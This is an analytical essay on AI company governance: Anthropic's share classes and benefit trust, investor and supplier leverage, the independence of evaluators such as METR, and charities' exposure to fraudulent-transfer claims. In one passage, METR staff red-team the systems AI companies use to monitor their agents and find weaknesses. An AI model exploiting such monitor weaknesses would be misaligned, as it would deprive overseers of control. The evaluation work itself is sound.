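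Anthropic addressed part of that worry when it applied to list its shares in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for investors, describes five classes of stock. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, left the terms unchanged.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
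| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but together at most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

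Together, the trust and the founders can thus choose the entire board. The founders' power does not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that together they own about a tenth of the company. If they give away 80% of those shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the votes. Issuing more stock does not dilute the Class F share. If Amazon or Google sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares normally gain votes, but the votes come out of the 49.9% that the founders don't control.

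Anthropic warns investors that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. According to a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), it also warns that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term. As an example of money it has passed up, Anthropic cites its choice to use computing power for research and safety rather than build image and video generators.

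Outside stockholders get a real say in two situations. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to cast the Class F votes, those votes follow the proportions of the Class A votes, so public stockholders would decide. The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to another Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A hostile buyer could not replace all the elected directors in one year, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

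Existing investors agreed to all this. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had to ask its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control. They gave up influence, and the preferred investors' own director, in exchange for shares they could soon sell at a very high price. A company short of money could hardly have obtained these terms, so the time to negotiate them is when investors are competing to invest.

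The same terms also limit the trust, which protects the mission much better against investors than against the founders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by an independent writer on AI, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's charter formally allows something close to what happened informally at OpenAI in 2023, when a popular chief executive and the staff defeated the board.

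Mowshowitz also sees the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. The trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. All four have experience with large institutions, but none made a career in AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among the trust's areas of expertise.

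Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model, which gives its directors time to object. But the detailed rules were still secret shortly before the listing. loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. A Wall Street Journal article, translated as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), similarly complained that the terms under which the trust can block important decisions are undisclosed. Secrecy weakens a safeguard like this one because outsiders can't tell when someone changes it.

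### Suppliers have leverage without votes

Amazon and Google cannot outvote anyone at Anthropic, but they provide much of its computing power and compete with it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, based on the October filing. A week later, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put all computing commitments at $895.4 billion, based on an amended version of that filing. The first figure probably covers only leases, while the second also includes cloud purchases.

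Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the larger sum equals about 13 years of revenue. Its revenue is growing quickly and it can spread the payments over many years, but it can't easily stop selling. If its safety staff wanted to withhold a profitable model for six months, the company would still have to pay its suppliers, which would put pressure on it to release the model even if no supplier made a threat.

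Suppliers depend on Anthropic too, since a firm that has built data centers for one customer will not want to cut it off. Anthropic can also move some work between Amazon's chips and Google's, and it has a team designing its own chips. This gives it more bargaining power than OpenAI had in 2023, when Microsoft was OpenAI's only large supplier. But the size of Anthropic's commitments matters as much as the number of suppliers, and using more suppliers does not reduce what it owes.

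### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Amodei described why future money is hard to turn down in a message to staff that WIRED published in July 2025. Anthropic was about to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei wrote that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was not thrilled about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought staying at the frontier of AI would be substantially harder without it.

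Amodei proposed to accept only a narrow financial investment that gave the Gulf states no control. Even so, he wrote, an investor who might join the next round has some soft power, because the company will find it harder to refuse that investor's other requests. He worried that the largest sums might be available only to companies that agreed to such requests, which could include building data centers in the region. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else, and to refuse any other requests the investors made.

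The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026. There is no public sign that either received anything beyond shares. But the influence Amodei described would not appear in a contract. The only signs of it, if any, would be criticism that nobody made or a policy that Anthropic softened before anyone complained.

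A company can resist demands more easily if it writes down in advance what it will refuse and gives the list to directors who did not negotiate the deal. Raising money from many investors also helps. Since its stock market listing, Anthropic has depended less on any one government's fund. But it can no longer choose who buys its Class A shares, though the founders' majority makes that less important.

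### Which safeguards have faced real pressure

Most of these protections are new, and several have never faced a serious dispute.

| Safeguard | Where | Record under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Investors without votes | Microsoft at OpenAI | Microsoft still helped reverse the board's decision in 2023 |
| Nonprofit control of the board | OpenAI | The nonprofit could dismiss Altman but could not make it last |
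| Cap on investors' returns | OpenAI | Investors got it removed in 2025 |
| Cap on one investor's stake | Google at Anthropic | No public dispute; it does not cover computing power |
| Trust that elects directors | Anthropic | No public conflict with management or investors |
| Founders' controlling share | Anthropic | In force only since November 2026 |
| Public benefit status | Both companies | No major ruling against either company |
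| Attorney general oversight | OpenAI | Preserved the nonprofit's formal control in 2025 |

According to court documents that became public in 2025, Google could own no more than 15% of Anthropic and had no votes, board seats or board observers. A limit like this prevents one investor from becoming indispensable as an owner, but it doesn't help if several investors want the same thing, as they did at OpenAI in 2023 and 2025.

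Public benefit status mainly protects directors who have already decided to put the mission first, because it makes it harder for stockholders to sue them for giving up some profit. But under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce the public purpose, so members of the public who might be harmed by an unsafe model cannot. At a listed company, a group of stockholders needs $2 million of stock to bring such a case. A company can also drop the status if its board proposes this and a majority of the votes supports it, unless its charter requires a larger share. At Anthropic, the founders alone have that majority, so they and the directors could drop the status if they wanted to.

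Attorneys general have the best record, because they forced a change that a company's leaders and investors had not planned. Their power comes from charity law, so it applies to OpenAI, which began as a charity, and in some form to every safety nonprofit, but not to Anthropic, which has always been a company. Enforcement also depends on elected officials who have many other cases and may settle for less than a critic would want.

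There has been no public fight over Anthropic's trust. The trust did not publicly object in 2026 when Anthropic gave up its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees agreed with the decision, objected in private, or had too little influence to matter. A short annual report from the trust, listing the decisions it reviewed and any it opposed, would show which was true and take little work to produce.

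### The case for taking investors' money

Amodei rejects the idea that raising money and building powerful models betray Anthropic's mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces his October reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy. Amodei argues for a "race to the top", in which a company raises industry standards by showing that it can build the technology responsibly. He believes this works far better when that company is at the frontier, and staying there takes more money than donors have ever given to AI safety. In his view, if Anthropic refused the money, companies that care less about safety would lead the industry.

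Amodei supports this with a list of things Anthropic did to its own disadvantage, including backing California's AI safety law, blocking dangerous uses in biology, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Calvin's list of worrying actions includes the abandoned safety commitment and a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of these better. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real and substantial, but found that Anthropic played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety to investors in its S-1 filing. He also concluded from the filing that the company would not slow development unless its rivals did too.

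Amodei's argument that refusing money would hand the frontier to others depends partly on where the money would go instead. MGX had already invested in OpenAI and xAI before it invested in Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have kept Gulf money from its rivals by refusing it, which supports his argument. But a third well-financed company also speeds up the race. His argument therefore works only if Anthropic's example slows or improves its rivals by more than its competition speeds them up, and nobody has measured either effect.

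Investors can also improve how an organization is run. They ask for audited accounts and credible plans, and a company listed on a stock market must publish facts it would otherwise keep private. Bankman-Fried's companies had outside investors, but none had enough power to make him keep proper books. A charity whose only funder admires its founder could have the same problem. It would benefit from accepting a demand for an audit or an independent director, even from a funder whose views on research it would ignore.

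Shutting investors out of decisions seems to cost a company in demand little money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to value the stock less, but the shares rose on their first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Lichtenberg cites data on technology companies that have listed in the US since 1980. Over three years, those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. The most promising companies are the ones that can insist on such terms, so this does not prove that limiting stockholders' power improves a company.

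Without powerful investors, someone else has to notice when the founders are wrong. At Anthropic this is the trust's job, but the trust left a board seat empty for at least five months in the year the company went public.

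## Keeping evaluators independent of the companies they judge

Outside evaluators can also notice when a company's founders are wrong, provided the evaluators do not depend on the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. He committed Anthropic to this at once and named METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, as a possible evaluator.

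Critics objected the same month. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, citing METR's friendships with AI company staff, its small size, its finances and Anthropic's ability to revoke any authority METR has. Bass (2026), a commentator on the social network X, called on Congress to investigate what he described as a network of safety groups living off Anthropic shares.

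An evaluator's income may depend on a company's success, its staff may be close to the people they judge, and it may need the company's permission to see anything worth reporting. Bass emphasizes the money most and Gyges the friendships, but the need for permission has had the clearest effect so far.

### From Anthropic shares to the groups that assess AI companies

Bass says METR is on Anthropic's payroll because Anthropic shares finance the foundation that funds most AI safety groups. Only part of this claim is documented.

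| Link | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna invested early in Anthropic | Moskovitz's own statement | Documented |
| They moved the shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 | Their spokesman | Documented, but the nonprofit is unnamed |
| That nonprofit is their foundation, Good Ventures | Bass's assertion | Inferred |
| Good Ventures supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money | Coefficient's own accounts of its funding | Documented |
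| Coefficient funds Redwood Research and Epoch AI | Grant announcements | Documented |
| Coefficient's money reaches METR | A $10 million grant from a RAND program that Coefficient financed | Reported by Gyges, who infers that it was meant for METR |

Bass also claims that Anthropic shares are most of what Good Ventures owns, and that they grew from $500 million in early 2025 to over $7.7 billion about 16 months later. The foundation's June 2024 accounts predate the transfer, so they cannot confirm this, but they allow a rough check. Good Ventures had $7.94 billion then. If those assets had not changed, a $7.7 billion stake would be 49% of the new total. At Anthropic's listing price in November, the stake would be worth roughly $12 billion, or about 60%.

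So the claim is plausible if Good Ventures holds the shares, and wrong if another nonprofit does. A gift of $500 million in shares should appear in the foundation's tax return for the year to June 2025, because American private foundations, unlike most other charities, have to publish the names of their large donors.

Besides the couple's financial tie to Anthropic, Moskovitz used to attend its board meetings as a nonvoting observer, according to the New York Times report that Jacobine reproduces. The couple's money now supports several groups that assess AI companies. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026. Epoch, which tracks AI progress and tests models, also does paid work for AI companies, including Google.

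METR is a weaker example of Bass's argument than Redwood or Epoch, because it does not list Coefficient among its funders. Gyges suspects that Coefficient used the RAND grant to fund METR indirectly, but admits to having no proof. Even if Gyges is right, $10 million is only about a seventh of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months, according to its *Updates*.

METR also has more direct links to Anthropic's investors. Its named supporters include Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and donors who follow the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations. Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz all invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Tallinn and Moskovitz funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. Jane Street bought some of the Anthropic shares that FTX's bankruptcy estate sold. These facts don't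 show how many shares these donors still own, but avoiding Coefficient's money does not separate METR from Anthropic's investors.

A rough calculation can show how strong a motive such a link would create. Suppose that Good Ventures holds $12 billion of Anthropic shares and that a damning report lowers their price by 10%, which would lose the foundation $1.2 billion. If it spends a tenth of its assets each year, its grants would fall by $120 million a year, of which perhaps half would have gone to AI safety. METR's $10 million is about 1% of what Coefficient spends on AI safety in a year, so METR's share of the cut would be around $600,000 a year. METR would probably lose far more if its donors learned that it had buried a bad result. Redwood, which gets about $35 million a year from Coefficient, would lose around $2 million on the same assumptions, or 6% of its grant.

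Bass's argument also overlooks how the shares would affect work on Anthropic's rivals. A foundation that owns part of Anthropic gains if OpenAI looks unsafe, so its grantees might be too harsh on OpenAI as well as too gentle on Anthropic. There is no sign of either bias in METR's record. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with a similar result.

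### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

Gyges's most serious objection concerns social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ones to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research center it shares with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient.

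METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in each assessment. It could hardly avoid them all, because few people understand how the leading models are trained, and most of them have worked at the same few companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, explained that it has to compete with those companies for staff. That creates another conflict, which Gyges does not mention, because an evaluator's employees may hope to work next for the company they are evaluating.

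AI evaluators probably find it harder to contradict a friend across the hall than a donor four steps away, though nobody has measured either effect among them. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. The review would be cheap for an organization with $71 million in new commitments, and it would show whether METR follows its conflict-of-interest policy.

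Even if METR's staff were perfectly independent, they could check only a small part of what Anthropic does, because METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has 5,300. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, on equipment the company provides.

### What METR can see and what it can publish

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts made by their employees or at their direction. But it does accept free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges values these in the millions of dollars and argues that METR is not independent if it takes them. The tokens matter less than this suggests, because METR could buy millions of dollars' worth itself if a company stopped giving them away, though it could not buy access to Anthropic's internal data.

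METR's terms have improved since its first tests of leading models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's view that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was an informal pilot and should not be called an audit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had narrower rights but used them much more.

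| METR's work | What METR saw | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| First tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Early models, in informal pilots | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| October 2026 review of Anthropic's report on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| November 2026 assessment of how fast AI speeds up research | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

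Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers, which is a reasonable aim for a safety-focused company. METR kept the right to say when a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, which makes its independence more important. Deeper access generally increases this reliance on trust, because the evaluator sees more information that the company wants to keep secret.

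Anthropic can also end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges treats this as the least of the objections, but it is the one METR cannot fix by choosing its donors or friends more carefully. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, could have asked for an outside review of the August risk report but had not.

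### METR's criticism of Anthropic, and Moskovitz's

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version called it plausible that the speedup exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

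METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what current models had done.

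The review is good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in print, but weaker evidence that it would do so when its finding would cost Anthropic money. Faster progress alarms people who worry about AI, but many investors would welcome it, and the assessment appeared two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares. In a less flattering review in May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed survey about the use of Anthropic's models. A harder test of METR's independence would be publishing a finding that gave Anthropic reason to hold back a profitable model.

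Moskovitz also criticized Anthropic publicly on the day of the listing, saying that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Grantees therefore have little reason to think he wants them to protect the share price. But he had already given the shares away, so the statement cost him no money, and whoever runs the unnamed nonprofit may disagree with him.

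A donor who thinks AI is moving too fast can also bias research the other way, because a group that wants the donor's support may be quicker to report danger than safety. Bass makes this charge too, claiming that money from Anthropic's success pays for alarm about AI, which then helps Anthropic get regulation that suits it. No finding by METR could count against this theory, because under it a reassuring report proves that METR is protecting Anthropic and an alarming one proves that METR is advertising for Anthropic.

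### Evidence from drug trials and pollution audits

The best figures on how a sponsor's money affects research come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%), so if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

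The sponsored studies were no worse than the others on the usual measures of quality, and they were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment (blinding). The bias probably enters through choices these measures don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the difference may not be bias, because companies prefer to fund trials of their most promising products.

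METR's position is quite different from a sponsored drug researcher's, because it takes no fee and Anthropic does not design its studies. The figures apply better to evaluators whom companies hire. They are also a reason to check what the company redacts afterwards and which models and dangers the evaluator examines in the first place, since a test that nobody ran would be harder to detect than a few points of bias in a score.

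Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a remedy with 473 factories. For about half of them, auditors were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and checked by a second team. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

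The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the pooled payment. It worked because a second team could measure the same chimney again, whereas a judgment about how fast AI is accelerating research is much harder to check when it is based on data that only one company has.

### Attacks that use funding as a weapon

Companies and campaigners also try to weaken critics by questioning their funding. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. They included Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether Musk was behind their campaigns.

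OpenAI had some basis for asking about donations. Musk was both suing OpenAI and competing with it, Encode had filed a brief on his side, and Musk had once given money to the Future of Life Institute. But the requests went well beyond donations, and Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that OpenAI also demanded his private messages about a California AI safety law. A group with a few employees may lose weeks of work answering such a demand, while a large foundation can pay lawyers to do it. A nonprofit that publishes its large donors and keeps their grant agreements in one place can at least answer questions about its funding quickly.

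The groups that spent on AI policy in the 2026 elections were often less open about their donors than the nonprofits under attack. Leading the Future, which opposes candidates who favor strict AI laws, got much of its money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its sister organization, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety laws and also does not have to name its donors.

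In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, Hashim pointed readers to an article by Veronica Irwin that called on AI safety campaign groups to be more open about their funders. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center, one of the organizations Bass accuses of spreading Anthropic's message. If the newsletter were obediently serving that purpose, it would have had little reason to promote a call for openness about funding.

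An accusation can be unfairly motivated and still be correct, so a board should check the facts before it answers. METR's clear rule against gifts from AI company staff helps with this, and it will matter more once Anthropic's employees can give away their shares. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises the concern that these employees' gifts could become the main income of the organizations meant to oversee Anthropic.

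However, the rule may not cover gifts made through pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, from which METR accepts money. If an Anthropic employee gives to one of these funds and the fund's staff choose to grant the money to METR, the gift was arguably not made at the employee's direction. METR could close this gap by asking each pooled fund to leave such money out of its grants to METR.

### Comparing the remedies

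The remedies differ in which kind of dependence they reduce, and most of them do nothing about access.

| Remedy | Money | Social ties | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Makes it visible | Makes it visible if staff report it | Shows that a redaction exists |
| Recusal | Removes individuals' stakes | Works if enough other staff remain | No effect |
| Funder sells its AI shares | Removes most of the conflict | No effect | No effect |
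| Pooled fund | Weakens each donor's hold | No effect | No effect |
| Levy on AI companies | Removes it if someone else picks the evaluator | No effect | Helps only if the law also requires access |
| Government payment | Replaces donors with politicians | No effect | Helps only if the law also requires access |
| Evaluators' own standards | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Little effect |

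Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but it works badly when it comes late. Epoch built a difficult mathematics test with OpenAI's money, but its contract barred it from saying so until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a model that did well on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch later admitted that it should have insisted on being able to tell them. Moskovitz and Tuna could remove much of the doubt about their stake by naming the nonprofit that holds it.

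Recusal works better in large organizations than in small ones. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. If METR applied the same rule to close friendships, it might have few people left who understood Anthropic's systems.

Selling the shares would address the cause of the financial conflict and protect grantees from a fall in AI stocks. But a funder that sells early gives up any later gains, which could be large. Coefficient and Good Ventures have a policy of giving away newly acquired AI shares, and they could apply the same policy to the old Anthropic stake if either of them controls it.

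Apollo charges companies market rates for evaluations, while METR refuses payment for them. Apollo rejects payment that depends on the result and takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Charging fees frees it from relying on donors who own AI shares, and fees may support more evaluators than donations will. But a customer can hire a different evaluator next year, and the drug studies suggest that banning payment that depends on the result does not remove the sponsor's influence. METR's approach is better for judging whether a company's safety claims are true, and Apollo's is adequate for technical tests that others can repeat.

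Anthropic uses both kinds of evaluator. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) states that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they judge and not depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, which also sells services built on Claude, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for such work exist yet.

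A levy could supply that money. A charge of 0.1% of revenue would raise $68 million a year from Anthropic alone if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of $17.0 billion a quarter. That is nearly as much as METR's recent commitments. The United States already funds its accounting watchdog with a compulsory fee on listed companies. The Gujarat experiment suggests the fee would do little good if companies could still choose their own evaluators. A levy would also require a law, and the companies would lobby over who spends the money.

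Governments already pay for some of this work. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice. Government money does not depend on AI share prices, but a minister who wants a company's investment may not welcome bad news about its models. Hashim argued that weak government testing left the public relying on OpenAI's own judgment of whether GPT-5.5 was safe to release.

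Evaluators have to protect their access by contract until a law requires it. METR has already won the right to say when Anthropic removes something important. It could also ask for a fixed term of at least a year, notice before Anthropic ends the arrangement, and the right to tell the public why it left. Anthropic could agree to all of these without revealing any secrets.

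## What a bankruptcy court can take back from a charity

A contract can protect a charity from a solvent funder, but it does not bind the funder's creditors. If the funder goes bankrupt, American law lets the person who manages the bankruptcy estate, usually called the trustee, ask a court to undo some of the funder's earlier payments. The law calls these payments fraudulent transfers, even if the recipient knew of no fraud, and sometimes even if no fraud occurred.

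### How a trustee undoes a payment

The Bankruptcy Code gives the trustee two grounds for undoing a payment. The first, actual fraud, applies when the debtor paid with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" creditors (section 548(a)(1)(A), as printed in govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 548*). The second, constructive fraud, requires no bad intent (section 548(a)(1)(B)). The debtor must have received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. It must also have been insolvent at the time, become insolvent by paying, been left with too little capital for its business, or expected to run up debts it could not repay.

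According to ABI's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*, the trustee must prove that the debtor was more likely than not insolvent. Proving intent to defraud requires clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard. Constructive fraud, which doesn't require proof of intent, is therefore usually the easier claim to bring against a charity.

On both grounds, section 548 lets the trustee look back two years from the bankruptcy filing. The period was one year until Congress changed the law in 2005. Section 544(b) often reaches further back, because it lets the trustee use any state law that one of the debtor's actual unsecured creditors could have used. Many states allow four or five years, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Should Charities Be Protected from the Claws of Fraudulent Transfer Laws?*. If the debtor owes federal taxes, the trustee may try to use the IRS's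 look-back period, which can be as long as ten years. Courts disagree on whether the law allows this tactic, which Bradley's *The IRS as Golden Creditor* (2021) discusses.

The trustee also has a deadline for suing, which is separate from the look-back period. Section 546(a), reproduced in govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 546*, normally sets it at two years after the bankruptcy begins. If the court appoints a first trustee during those two years, the trustee has at least one year from the appointment to sue. The right to sue ends when the bankruptcy closes, even if the deadline hasn't passed. FTX's lawyers sued one AI nonprofit on 8 November 2024, three days before the deadline.

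A donor might file for bankruptcy almost two years after making a gift, and the trustee might sue almost two years after that. A charity can therefore face a federal claim nearly four years after receiving the gift, or nearly six years after if the claim is under a state law with a four-year lookback period. By then most charities will have spent the money.

A charity may have to repay money it has already spent. Once a court has undone a payment, section 550 lets the trustee recover the property or, if the court so orders, its value. The trustee can collect from the first recipient or any later one, but only once in total. A later recipient is protected if it gave value in good faith and did not know that a court could undo the original payment, according to the text on FindLaw. The trustee has one year after the court undoes the payment to start collecting.

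### Why good faith does not protect a gift

A first recipient has to rely on section 548(c), which lets someone who acted in good faith keep a payment only to the extent that they gave the debtor value for it. A shop that sold the debtor $10,000 of desks at the normal price can keep the $10,000, because the creditors can sell the desks. A charity that accepted a $10,000 gift can't keep it under this section, even if it acted in good faith, because it gave the debtor nothing that the creditors could use.

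The best-known ruling on this point came from the federal appeals court in Chicago. Michael Douglas, a commodities trader, ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors "profits" out of later investors' money. Between 1987 and 1989 his companies raised $30 million by promising returns of 10% to 20% a month. He gave more than $2 million to 16 charities, according to Christianity Today's *Tainted Funds Must Be Returned*. After the scheme collapsed, a court appointed a receiver to take over his property, much as a bankruptcy trustee would. The receiver demanded the donations back, and nine charities settled.

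In *Scholes v. Lehmann*, Chief Judge Posner (1995) ruled against five religious organizations that had appealed a judgment of $509,000. They had already spent all the money they were given, mostly on missionary work but also on earthquake relief and a children's dormitory in Africa. The ruling applied Illinois law, which was similar to the federal law on constructive fraud. Posner compared the gifts to stolen cash that a thief drops into a church's collection plate. The church does not become the owner of that cash, and he thought the case of a gift of money obtained by fraud was only slightly harder.

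The charities argued that they could not return money they no longer had. Posner answered that such a defense would encourage everyone who received suspect money to spend it at once. The charities also asked the court for a charitable exemption. Posner conceded that the balance might favor them if judges could weigh the fairness of each case, but said only a legislature could create an exemption.

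Posner considered how charities could protect themselves against such judgments. He doubted that they could screen their donors, and Temasek's failure to spot the fraud at FTX after eight months of checks supports his view. Holding cash reserves would work but be expensive. He thought insurance was possible in principle, but suspected that no religious group had bought any, perhaps because such lawsuits were rare.

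The law treats a charity that invests with a fraudster better than one that accepts a gift. Joseph Phillips, an innocent investor, put about $2.5 million into Douglas's scheme and came out almost $300,000 ahead. Posner made him return the profit but let him keep the amount he had invested, since he had given value for it. By the same reasoning, a charity that had invested its endowment with Douglas would have had to return only its gains, while a charity that accepted a donation had to return all of it.

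### The presumption of fraud in Ponzi schemes

A donor's intent can be difficult to prove, so many courts presume that a bankrupt donor made its payments with intent to defraud if the trustee proves that it ran a Ponzi scheme. Patterson Belknap's *Independent Examiner in FTX Bankruptcy Case* explains that someone who runs such a scheme knows it must eventually collapse, and therefore knows that creditors will lose money.

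The American Cancer Society won an important case about this shortcut in 2012. Giant Operating, a Texas company, had raised about $13.4 million for oil and gas drilling, and a securities regulator accused its owner of spending much of the money on himself. Giant and related companies had given the charity at least $240,000 as sponsors of its Cattle Baron's Ball. A district court called the business "Ponzi-like", presumed an intent to defraud, and ordered the charity to repay everything.

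The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed the decision. In *American Cancer Society v. Cook*, Chief Judge Jones (2012) found no evidence that Giant had paid any investor with another investor's money. Without such payments there was no Ponzi scheme, and the receiver had little other evidence that the donations were meant to lure investors. Jones also refused to impose a constructive trust, a remedy that would have treated the money as the investors' property. The charity had relied on the donations when it spent considerable sums on the ball, and Jones thought that this and its charitable status tilted the balance in its favor.

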